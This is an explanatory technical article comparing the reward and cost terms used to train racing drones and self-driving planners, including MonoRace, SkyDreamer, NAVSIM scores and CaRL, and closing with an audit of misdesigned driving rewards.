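Lap time is a poor signal for training a policy, because the simulator can't compute it until the drone completes a lap, and an untrained policy crashes long before that. Song and colleagues instead rewarded the distance gained at each step along the straight line between one gate and the next. Later racing papers often use the reduction in distance to the centre of the next gate, $g$:

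$$r_{\text{prog}}=\lVert p_{k-1}-g\rVert-\lVert p_k-g\rVert$$

Before discounting, this reward adds up to the same total for a slow drone as for a fast one over the same course. The fast drone still scores higher because discounting reduces the value of later rewards, and because it passes more gates in an episode of fixed length.

### The MonoRace reward

Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, describe the drone from Delft University of Technology that won the main time trial at the Abu Dhabi autonomous racing competition in April 2025. It also beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. The drone weighs 966 grams, has a single camera and had to fly two laps through 11 gates. Leaving out two penalties on motor commands, one of which the team added after an early policy overheated the motors, the reward at each step is

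$$r=\lambda_{p}\min(\Delta d,\,v_{\max}\Delta t)+\lambda_{g}G-\lambda_{\Omega}\lVert\Omega\rVert^2-\lambda_{o}\,e\,G-\lambda_{c}\,\theta\,V-\lambda_{x}X$$

$\Delta d$ is the drone's progress in metres towards the next gate, $\Omega$ is its rate of rotation, $e$ is its distance from the gate's centre as it passes through, and $\theta$ is the angle between the camera's axis and the next gate. The other three symbols equal 1 or 0. $G$ is 1 in the step when the drone passes a gate, $V$ is 1 when $\theta$ exceeds 60 degrees, and $X$ is 1 when the drone collides with something.

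The team trained several policies and named each after its best real time in seconds. M16 was the fastest and M23 the most reliable.

| | M16 | M23 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, per metre | 0 | +1, capped at 10 m/s |
| Passing a gate | +30 | +1.5 |
| Body rate, per (rad/s)² | 0 | −0.001 |
| Gate offset, per metre | −2 | −1.5 |
| Camera more than 60° off the gate, per radian | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
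| Real flights completed | 1 of 4 | 38 of 43 |
| Mean time of completed flights | 16.56 s | 23.69 s |

M16 gets no reward for approaching a gate, which would normally make learning very slow, so the team started its training from M17, a policy that had already learned the track with a progress reward. M16's bonus for passing a gate is 30 points, three times the crash penalty, and passing 20 centimetres off centre deducts only 0.4 points. For M23, the same error deducts 0.3 points, a fifth of the 1.5-point bonus.

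M23's progress reward stops increasing above 10 metres per second. This cap is meant to discourage unsafe speed, but a drone that flies faster still collects gate bonuses sooner. In real flights M23 averaged 14.4 metres per second and reached 20. The body-rate penalty may restrain the drone more than the cap does in tight turns. The simulator advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, so the progress reward is at most 0.1 points per step, and the penalty for rotating at 10 radians per second cancels all of it.

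The camera penalty is a proxy for knowing where the drone is, because the drone works out its position from the gates it sees. If M16 points its camera 90 degrees away from the next gate for one second, it loses about 16 points, more than the penalty for a crash, while M23 loses about 1.6 points for the same error.

The completion rates don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two policies also differ in camera angle, in the size of the gates they trained on and in how much the simulated physics varied. Four flights is also a very small sample. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of M23's failures to development or hardware problems. In simulation M16 completed 94 of 100 flights, but the simulator doesn't properly model the errors in the position estimate that caused some of the real crashes.

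### A safety margin in the collision geometry

MonoRace builds much of its safety margin into the size of the simulated gates rather than the reward weights. The simulator treats the drone as a point. A real gate has an opening 1.5 metres across, but the training gates have openings of 0.40 metres for M23 and 0.55 metres for M16, with two gates at 0.45. The simulator registers a collision if the point passes outside the smaller opening.

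M23's centre must therefore stay within 0.20 metres of the gate's centre, sideways and vertically. The edge of the real opening is 0.75 metres from the centre, which leaves 0.55 metres on each side for the drone's body and for errors. If the propeller tips reach 0.15 metres from the drone's centre, the true margin is about 0.40 metres. For M16, it is about 0.33 metres for most gates. With these small openings, 93 per cent of the real opening's area counts as a collision for M23 and 87 per cent for M16.

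The simulated gates are also thick, at 1 metre for M23 and 0.8 metres for M16. If the narrow opening runs through the full depth, a drone flying straight can deviate from a head-on approach by at most about 22 degrees for M23 and 35 degrees for M16. The crash weight is 10 in both, so comparing the weights alone would not reveal this difference.

The rule for the floor is different. Contact counts as a collision only above 10 metres per second for M16 and 2 metres per second for M23, so M16 could touch the floor quite fast in training without a crash penalty.

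Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also build a margin into the geometry. In their simulated forest, a collision occurs when the distance from the drone to an obstacle's centre falls below the sum of the obstacle's radius, the drone's arm length and an extra safety distance. They add a penalty for each nearby obstacle at every step:

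$$r_s=-0.05\sum_i e^{-d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$ in metres. Moving from 1 metre to half a metre away from a tree adds a penalty of about 0.012 points per step, which the drone can recover with 1.2 centimetres of progress. Such a weak term mostly helps the policy choose between routes that take about the same time.

### Comparing crash penalties

Published crash penalties range from 0 to 30 points, but they can't be compared directly because the numbers have no common unit. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a crash penalty is meaningful only relative to the rewards a drone can earn. In *Dream to Fly* (Romero, Shenai and colleagues, 2025), drones trained to fly from camera images lose 4 points for a collision and gain 10 for passing a gate.

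| Policy | Crash penalty | Equivalent in gates | Equivalent in metres of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dream to Fly* | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| MonoRace M16 | 10 | 0.33 | no progress reward |
| MonoRace M23 | 10 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 30 | no gate bonus | 30 |

M16 and M23 have the same crash penalty, but relative to the reward for passing a gate, it is 20 times as large in M23. M16's penalty is two and a half times as large as the one in *Dream to Fly*, but slightly smaller relative to the gate reward.

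The conversion is still incomplete, because a crash usually also ends the episode, and the lost future reward can easily exceed the printed penalty.

Song and colleagues made the penalty depend on where the drone hits:

$$r_T=-\min\left[\left(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\right)^2,\;20\right]$$

where $d_g$ is the distance from the crash to the gate's centre and $w_g$ is the gate's width. Clipping the middle of one side of the frame, half a gate width from the centre, deducts only 0.25 points. The maximum of 20 applies only to a drone that misses by about four and a half gate widths. This makes sense as a way to teach aim, since a near miss scores better than a wild one. As a measure of damage it is close to useless, because the drone may hit the frame at full speed and break.

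### Flying without a crash penalty

Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, dropped the gate-collision penalty altogether. Their policy, from the same university as MonoRace, turns processed camera images directly into motor commands. Its reward is

$$r=5\,r_{\text{prog}}-r_{\text{rate}}+30\,r_{\text{gate}}$$

where $r_{\text{gate}}$ is 1 at the centre of a gate and falls to 0 at the edge. Invisible gates in front of and behind each real gate give the same bonus, and together the three form a collision volume that allows for the gate's thickness and the drone's size.

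A collision ends the episode with a final reward of zero. Verraest and colleagues found that an explicit penalty slowed learning and gave no benefit beyond the loss of future reward. This is plausible because the lost reward is already large. The policy acts 90 times a second with a discount factor of 0.997, so future steps are together worth about 333 times the reward of one step. A drone that approaches the gates at 10 metres per second earns about 0.56 points of progress per step, so it loses roughly 185 points by crashing, even before counting lost gate bonuses. Subtracting another 10 would hardly change the total. The loss depends on how much reward lay ahead, regardless of what the drone hit or how hard.

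The real drone takes off from a raised podium, and the simulator doesn't compute the forces between the two, so a policy that accelerated forward immediately might drag the real drone across the podium. To prevent this, Verraest and colleagues end the episode if the drone is less than half a metre above the ground and is either descending faster than 1 metre per second or tilted by more than 60 degrees in roll or pitch. The policy learns to climb first and then accelerate. In the code this counts as a "ground collision", although the drone can trigger it without touching anything and can touch the ground gently while level without triggering it.

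The rotation penalty $r_{\text{rate}}$ discourages fast rotation, which blurs the camera image and can exceed the range of the gyroscope. It grows exponentially with the sum of the rotation rates about the three axes until that sum reaches 17 radians per second. At 10 radians per second the penalty is about 0.001 points per step, and at 17 it is 1.3, more than twice the progress reward at 10 metres per second.

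SkyDreamer has no camera-view penalty either. The camera is its policy's only view of the gates, so the drone flies worse when the camera points away from them, and the policy learned to face them without a separate term. *Dream to Fly* reports the same behaviour.

### Penalties that grow with approach speed

Most of these proximity and crash terms ignore speed, although a drone that drifts towards a wall is in much less danger than one that flies at it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, a system for training drones and transferring the policies to hardware, include speed in one of their formulas for avoiding obstacles:

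$$r=-v_c\,\max\left(1-c,\;0\right)^2+\lambda_{19}\ln\left(1+e^{\lambda_{20}c}\right)$$

Here $v_c$ is the speed of approach towards the nearest obstacle and $c$ is the clearance, the distance to the obstacle minus the drone's radius. At half a metre of clearance, this part deducts 0.5 points per step for an approach at 2 metres per second and 2.5 points for one at 10. It deducts nothing for hovering beside a wall or flying fast parallel to it.

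The speed-dependent part of the formula is zero whenever the clearance is more than 1 metre, so it doesn't distinguish a fast approach from a slow one until the last metre. At 10 metres per second, the drone covers that metre in a tenth of a second and would have to brake at about five times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time. A policy can still learn to brake earlier, because training takes later penalties into account.

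Without discounting, multiplying by speed also doesn't penalise a fast collision more than a slow one in total. Doubling the approach speed doubles the penalty at each step but halves the number of steps near the wall, so a drone that flies straight into the wall receives the same total at any speed. If the penalty depended on distance alone, the faster drone would receive a smaller total because it would spend fewer steps near the wall. The speed factor removes that advantage, but engineers would have to square the speed to give the faster collision a larger total. Under the present formula, the total depends on how close the drone gets, and stopping half a metre from the wall incurs one eighth of the total for reaching it.

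The logarithmic part rewards clearance at any speed, as long as both of its factors are positive. *E2E-Fly* also offers a simpler term, $\lambda_{18}/(d+b)$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and $b$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The paper describes this term as discouraging closeness, but also states that all weights are positive unless otherwise specified. As printed, the term therefore rewards the drone for flying close to obstacles. A minus sign is probably missing, but an engineer who copied the formula literally would train the wrong behaviour.

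### What the drone rewards leave out

The MonoRace policy receives information about its own drone's motion and the gates, but not about other aircraft. This made no difference in the time trial. In the race with four autonomous drones flying at once, the MonoRace drone took off first, caught up with slower drones and flew into one of them. Bahnam and colleagues attribute its third place to the lack of collision avoidance. A penalty for hitting other drones wouldn't have been enough, because the policy couldn't detect them.

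These reward functions have no terms for people either, whether in the drone's path or below it. MonoRace's crash penalty is 10 points for every gate collision, regardless of the drone's speed or where the wreckage lands. The drone carries about 385 joules of kinetic energy at its top recorded speed of 28.2 metres per second, compared with 12 at 5 metres per second.

The reward also doesn't account for errors in the drone's own position estimate. In training, the MonoRace policy receives the exact simulated position, which the simulator also uses to compute the reward, but the real drone has only an estimate. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, which corrupted the estimate and caused two crashes in M17's seven flights. By the test for separating bad costs from bad perception, these were perception failures, although the policy had no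 penalty for manoeuvres that overloaded the sensor. The team left the reward unchanged and fixed the estimator by having the software switch to accelerations predicted by a model of the drone when the accelerometer overloaded. M17 completed all three flights with this correction. The narrow gates used in training give some protection against small position errors, but not against an estimate that drifts by metres.

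### Racing, delivery and inspection

A race is an unusually simple setting for a cost function. The organisers fix the gates, the drone's task is to finish quickly, and a crash usually means broken parts and a lost race. *Learning Generalizable Policy for Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Drone Racing* (Liu, 2024) reports that much racing research leaves out obstacles. A delivery drone may meet trees, wires and people that aren't on its map, and it has to land. An inspection drone has to fly close to a structure to photograph it, so a penalty that always grows with closeness works against its task. It would be better to penalise the drone for flying either closer or farther than a preferred distance.

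Some of the published terms in *E2E-Fly* fit this kind of work. For hovering and landing, it penalises overall speed and rewards a descent that slows near the ground:

$$r=\frac{\lambda_{16}}{1+\left|v_h+v_z\right|}$$

$v_z$ is the vertical speed, negative when the drone descends, and $v_h$ is a target descent speed proportional to height, within a set minimum and maximum. If the target at touchdown is 0.2 metres per second, a drone that lands at that speed receives the full $\lambda_{16}$, and one that lands at 5.2 metres per second receives a sixth of it. The term never becomes negative, so a hard landing can lose at most $\lambda_{16}$ in that step, and any larger reduction has to come from the crash penalty.

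In *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, MAVLab, the Delft group behind MonoRace, suggests using its methods to optimise energy use or safety instead of time, and mentions carrying blood samples and defibrillators. For a delivery route, one simple safety cost would be

$$c_{\text{people}}=\sum_s p_s\,n_s$$

where $p_s$ is the chance that the drone fails over section $s$ of the route and $n_s$ is the number of people it would then be likely to hit. The weight on this cost would set how many minutes a defibrillator may arrive late to avoid flying over a crowded square.

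## What planners and training rewards for self-driving cars contain

Like a drone, a self-driving car has to make progress and avoid obstacles, but it also shares the road with people who expect it to stay in its lane and obey traffic rules. Many planners generate a set of candidate paths for the next few seconds, predict the outcome of each, and follow the one with the best score. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such planner, PDM-Closed, which researchers often use for comparison. It combines different target speeds with different sideways offsets from the middle of the lane, then simulates and scores each combination. Other teams use reinforcement learning to train a driving policy, with similar terms in the reward.

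### Terms in a path's score

Planners usually represent the car and everything around it as rectangles, and treat a predicted overlap as a collision. To keep some distance, engineers can enlarge the car's rectangle. Nav2 gets a similar effect by penalising paths that come within a set margin of a collision, with a default weight of 20.0. Enlarging the rectangle can make the car too cautious. A car 2 metres wide, with 30 centimetres added on each side, won't enter a gap of 2.5 metres even at walking pace.

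Another method is to predict which patches of road other people and vehicles will occupy. A simple version adds up the probabilities for the patches that the car would cover:

$$c_{\text{occ}}=\sum_t\sum_{m\in F_t}p_t(m)$$

Here $F_t$ is the set of patches under the car at time $t$, and $p_t(m)$ is the chance that something else is on patch $m$. A person the perception system misses adds nothing to this cost. A pedestrian who fills one patch adds less than a truck that fills ten, so engineers who want to protect pedestrians have to correct for size.

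Time to collision is the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their present speed and direction. For a car directly behind another, it is

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{v-v_{\text{ahead}}}\qquad\text{when } v>v_{\text{ahead}}$$

where $d$ is the gap and the two $v$'s are the speeds. Jaeger and colleagues move every vehicle forward at constant speed for one second, in steps of 0.2 seconds, and record a violation if the car's rectangle meets another. A car that closes on the one ahead at 5 metres per second therefore fails once the gap is less than 5 metres.

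The usual test for road edges is whether every corner of the car stays on the drivable surface. Jaeger and colleagues also use a factor that falls from 1 in the middle of the lane to 0 at the lane marking, and another that falls from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. Engineers normally measure progress as the distance covered along the route. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewarding speed alone also rewards a car for driving away from its destination.

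Comfort terms set limits on acceleration and jerk. Jaeger and colleagues list the limits they used in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded traffic, and CARLA, a simulator with invented towns.

| Quantity | nuPlan | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | 9 m/s² |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ | 30 m/s³ |

The nuPlan limits come from recordings of human drivers. CARLA has no comparable recordings, and Jaeger and colleagues chose wide limits that the policy could meet, while warning that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car. An emergency stop on a dry road reaches about 8 m/s², so it fails the nuPlan test whatever the reason for braking. Abouelazm and colleagues note that penalties for hard braking can conflict with safety. The braking limits on Uber's test cars raise the same conflict.

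### A following-distance example

Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision to distance because a short distance isn't always dangerous, but time to collision doesn't discourage tailgating at a steady speed. If one car follows another and both hold 80 km/h, the gap isn't shrinking, so the follower passes the time-to-collision test whether it is 2 metres behind or 50. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s², a follower 2 metres behind that doesn't brake will hit it in 0.7 seconds.

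Jaeger and colleagues used a more explicit rule when they rebuilt Think2Drive, an earlier learned planner whose code is not public. They had to infer some of its settings, so the original may differ. The target speed depends on the distance $d$ to the vehicle ahead, in metres:

$$v_{\text{target}}=0.8\,v_{\text{limit}}\times\frac{\min(\max(d-8,\,0),\,12.5)}{12.5}$$

| Distance to vehicle ahead | Target where the limit is 50 km/h | Target where the limit is 100 km/h |
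|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 14.25 m | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 20.5 m or more | 40 km/h | 80 km/h |

The same 20.5 metres allows full speed on both roads. The car covers that distance in 1.8 seconds at 40 km/h and 0.9 seconds at 80 km/h. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, stopping within 20.5 metres takes braking of 3 m/s² from 40 km/h but 12 m/s² from 80 km/h, which is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver. The target speed gives a trained policy no reason to slow down earlier, though the policy may learn to do so to avoid the crash penalty.

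A separate reward for distance travelled offsets most of the penalty for exceeding the target speed. Driving 1 metre per second too fast deducts 0.13 points per step. The policy chooses an action every tenth of a second. If a step is the same length, the extra distance adds 0.10 points, leaving a net loss of about 0.03.

Some values for real cars are public. openpilot is open-source software from comma.ai that steers a car and controls its speed while a human supervises. An April 2024 copy of *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner* lists acceleration limits for cruising: 1.6 m/s² from a standstill, 1.2 at 10 m/s, 0.8 at 25 m/s and 0.6 at 40 m/s. At 80 km/h the limit works out at about 0.87 m/s², roughly a third of what nuPlan counts as comfortable. A second table, for turns, limits total acceleration to 1.7 m/s² at 20 m/s and 3.2 at 40 m/s. These limits don't show how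 openpilot weighs a short gap against a jerky ride. The file imports a separate model predictive controller for that.

### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark that scores planners on recordings of real traffic. In the first version, which *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, the planner receives sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The score is

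$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. Each is between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of TTC, EP and C, multiplied by NC and DAC. A zero in NC or DAC therefore makes the whole score zero, but within the average, good progress can make up for a near miss. The next table applies the formula to invented paths.

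| Path | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full progress, no faults | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Stands still safely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Full progress, near miss | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Brakes hard, avoids near miss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Hits a static object, otherwise perfect | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hits a pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

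A near miss scores higher than the hard stop that would have avoided it whenever the stop fails the comfort test and leaves the car with less than 40 per cent of the available progress.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the second version. It adds driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC) to the terms that multiply, and lane keeping (LK) to the average. It also has two comfort terms, HC and EC:

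$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The extra terms reduce the time-to-collision test's weight in the average from 42 per cent to 31. If a hard stop fails both comfort terms, it now scores lower than the near miss unless it preserves at least 80 per cent of the progress. Neither version has a term for stop signs or the speed limit.

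The second version also tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. After scoring the first four seconds, it places the planner at several positions near the recorded endpoint, with artificial camera images, and scores it again. It gives more weight to positions close to where the planner's own path ended, then multiplies the scores from the two stages. Across 83 planners, the combined scores explained about 80 per cent of the variation in scores from a fuller simulation, compared with 70 per cent for a single stage. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the test predicts how a real vehicle performs.

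PDM-Closed scored highest on the leaderboard in March 2026, with 56.6 against 54.5 for a learned planner called DrivoR. PDM-Closed did worse on collisions in the first stage, scoring 94.4 out of 100 against DrivoR's 99.1, even though it receives the true positions of the objects around it and DrivoR doesn't. It scored 100 for progress against DrivoR's 75.4, partly because NAVSIM measures progress relative to what PDM-Closed itself achieves.

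### Collisions that NAVSIM excuses

NAVSIM ignores some collisions that it doesn't count as the car's fault, such as when another vehicle hits it from behind or while it is standing still. This makes sense when the other vehicles replay a recording, because they can't brake for a car that stops where it didn't in the recording. But it gives planners little reason to consider what is behind them. *NAVSIM* suggests that this may be why a planner with only front-facing cameras scored 83.8, about the same as planners with cameras on all sides. CARLA, by contrast, counts the collision against the car even when another vehicle runs a red light and hits it from behind.

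For a collision with a static object, the NC term falls to 0.5 instead of 0. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the same rule for objects that aren't traffic participants. The score is the same at any speed and for any static object, whether a traffic cone or a concrete barrier. This matters less for walls beyond the edge of the road, because a car that leaves the drivable area scores zero anyway. HUGSIM, another driving benchmark, also checks for collisions with buildings, fences and vegetation, according to *Latent-WAM* (2026).

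The second version of NAVSIM also excuses violations that the human driver committed in the same scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) explains that if the human scores 0 on a term, the planner gets 1. This filter lets a car cross into the opposite lane to pass a parked van, as the human did. But if the human ran a red light, any planner can run it in that scene without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving isn't always safe. Papers may also apply the filter differently in their published scores. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for results from before and after a correction to the filter.

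### Planners trained on the score

The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, Hydra-MDP, learned to predict each of the benchmark's terms for many candidate paths. It combined those predictions with a measure of similarity to human driving and chose the path with the best combined score. It later scored 91.3 on the public leaderboard, against 83.9 for TransFuser, the planner it extended. *iPad* (2025) computes the benchmark's official terms for its proposed paths during training, including a time-to-collision term with a 1-second threshold. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) also plans by scoring candidate paths.

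These planners use the benchmark score as part of their cost signal. The score penalizes hitting a barrier no more than hitting a cone, so training on it doesn't teach a planner to avoid barriers more than cones. A high NAVSIM score can't reveal this problem because it is calculated with the same rule.

To make the reward follow the nuPlan metric more closely, Jaeger and colleagues gave their policy nuPlan's own weights (5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort). They also doubled the amount of training. The policy's score in non-reactive traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9. Comfort improved from 89.1 to 97.1 and progress from 94.4 to 96.1, while the collision score fell from 97.4 to 97.2. The new policy scored slightly higher overall than a replay of the human drivers with nuPlan's standard controller, which got 93.5, but the replay did better on collisions,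 with 98.8. With perfect tracking of the recorded path, the human score was 96.4.

### GIGAFLOW

The largest published experiment with a driving reward comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, using self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the road users. The reward covers reaching the goal, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, speed, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and time.

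GIGAFLOW gives each simulated driver its own random reward weights, which the policy receives as input. One neural network therefore controls both cautious and reckless drivers. An engineer can also choose the weights after training, so in this case the cost signal still influences the finished policy.

Several later papers copied this design and printed their numbers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), a collision with another vehicle earns

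$$r=-C\,(1+0.1v)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $C$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses $-(\alpha+0.1v)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 in training and fixed at 3 afterwards. The formulas look alike but treat the most reckless drivers differently. At 20 metres per second, a driver with the lowest weight loses nothing under the first formula and 2 points under the second.

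Both penalties rise slowly with speed. Doubling the speed from 10 to 20 metres per second quadruples the car's kinetic energy, but raises the first penalty by half and the second, at its final weight, by a quarter. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies a fixed penalty by $v^2+0.5$, so it also roughly quadruples over that range.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* also deducts up to 0.01 points for every step in which acceleration exceeds 3 m/s², so a driver loses at most 0.1 points for ten steps of hard braking. A crash at 20 metres per second deducts 3 points from a driver with $C=1$, but only 0.06 from one with $C=0.02$. On these two terms alone, the second driver would score higher by crashing than by taking the full braking penalty. Such drivers are useful as hazards for the others to learn from, but their weights are unsuitable for a real car.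 *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses fixed weights in its full reward, with 3.0 for collisions and 0.05 for comfort.

Discounting causes a further problem at traffic lights, because waiting delays the reward for arriving. If a red light is long enough, running it could yield more total reward than waiting, even after the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with this by limiting red lights to 10 seconds in training. They report that the policy also waited at the much longer lights that occasionally appeared in benchmarks.

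The trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation, where the other drivers were mostly versions of itself. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may behave unpredictably around humans, whose habits the reward doesn't encode. A little human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a policy trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9 per cent of tests with rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8 per cent, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8 per cent.

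### The CaRL reward

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a reward without so many competing terms. Roach, an earlier CARLA planner, earned points at every step for driving at a suitable speed, which at a red light is zero. It sometimes learned to stay put when the light turned green, because another red light would soon bring more easy points. CaRL instead pays only for completing the route:

$$r_t=\text{RC}_t\times\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

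$\text{RC}_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in the current step, and each $p$ is a factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser fault. A car on the wrong side of the road gets no reward for its progress. A time-to-collision violation halves the reward, as does breaking all six comfort limits at once. A collision ends the episode and incurs a final penalty $T$ of 1 point.

A car can earn at most 100 points over the whole route, so it gains nothing by waiting at a green light. As with the SkyDreamer drone, a crash loses more points when more reward lay ahead. A car that crashes after driving 60 per cent of the route perfectly loses the remaining 40 points plus 1 more, while one that crashes at 99 per cent loses 2 points in total.

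In nuPlan, where the simulation continues after the car finishes its route, policies drove aggressively to make progress and did less to avoid collisions. To counter this, Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus of 0.4 points for each of the 150 steps and reduced the weight on the original reward to 40 per cent. A time-to-collision violation still halves the main reward until the end of the episode, so a second near miss probably brings no further penalty.

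In the CARLA simulator, CaRL reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach and 73 for a rule-based planner that receives extra information about each scenario.

### The range of published rewards

Abouelazm and colleagues sort the terms in driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They cite 12 papers that use a fixed penalty for any collision, however severe. Some others vary the penalty with speed, damage or the kind of road user. Nine papers leave out comfort. None of the papers they reviewed treats the speed limit as a strict constraint or properly accounts for fuel or other running costs.

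Thirteen of the papers add up the terms without weighting them by priority. Others tune weights by hand or estimate them from recorded human driving. Abouelazm and colleagues object that fixed weights can't reflect how the right balance varies with the situation. They also mention that a car facing an obstacle might crash because waiting is penalized more than crashing. Knox and colleagues examine this trade-off in detail in their audit of published driving rewards.

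### Rulebooks and safe distances

A rulebook replaces the weights with an order of priority. Formally, it is a pair $\langle R,\le\rangle$, where $R$ is a set of rules and $\le$ specifies which rules take precedence. The planner compares two paths by how badly each breaks the most important rules. It considers a lower rule only if the higher ones don't decide between the paths, so extra comfort or progress can't make up for a collision.

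Ranking objectives also creates problems. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. The car waits indefinitely if the line rule ranks above progress, but crosses the line to save even one second if progress ranks higher. Engineers can add a higher-ranked rule against blocking the road for more than 30 seconds, for example, but they then have to choose that time limit. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer rulebooks to a strict ranking of every objective, partly because a rulebook can treat some rules as equally important.

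Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, takes a different approach with its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, or RSS. These sit on top of the planner and define the smallest safe gap from worst-case assumptions. For a car following another in the same lane, the formula is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\text{ahead}}^2}{2b_{\text{ahead}}}\right)$$

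The rear car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\text{ahead}}$. The minimum gap is about 48 metres for the two cars at 80 km/h from the earlier example, if the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking is 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front. Any gap between these cars passes the time-to-collision test, and the Think2Drive reward sets the gap at 20.5 metres.

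Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a planner can't accept less than the minimum gap to make faster progress, but the size of that gap depends on what engineers assume. If they assume that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the minimum gap shrinks to 38 metres. Choosing such limits therefore involves some of the same judgement as choosing a weight in a cost function. Abouelazm and colleagues found no reinforcement-learning approach that used RSS.

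### What companies disclose

Companies publish more about how they train driving software than about the weights in the cars they put on the road. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the company uses self-play for its self-driving trucks because the most dangerous interactions are too rare to learn from ordinary driving. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces AlpaGym, a training system with default reward functions. Developers can change these functions, so the defaults don't show what any particular car uses. Apple's paper describes a research policy tested in simulators.

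Robotaxi operators generally keep their planners' cost terms and weights private. Some become public only after a failure, as the "damage score" did in a Waymo recall filing.

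## What the formulas imply before any robot moves

Anyone with a published reward function can calculate how it scores a crash, a detour or a long wait without training a policy or running a robot. The calculation shows which of two outcomes scores higher, but not whether a trained policy would ever reach the higher-scoring one, and it isn't evidence that any robot has done so.

### An audit of driving rewards

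Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of analysis to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving policies. They arbitrarily picked 10 for closer study and had to ask the papers' authors for missing details on 9 of them. Their eight checks are below. Failing any of the first four means the reward is flawed, and failing any of the others is a warning.

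| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for a way of driving rather than for an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, arguably 15 |
| Preference order | A worse trip outscores a better one | 7 of the 9 rewards tested |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts too much risk | All 9 |
| Learnable loophole | The policy does something undesirable because it pays | One mild case |
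| Missing attribute | No term for an outcome that matters | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, discount factor, time step or termination rule | 9 of 10 |

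Shaping usually speeds up learning, but it can change which policy is best. One of the 19 papers penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some shaping methods are proven to leave the best policy unchanged. Of the 10 papers studied closely, 8 used shaping, and none of them discussed such a guarantee. The mild loophole came from a racing game, where the reward kept the car in the middle of the track and off the fastest line.

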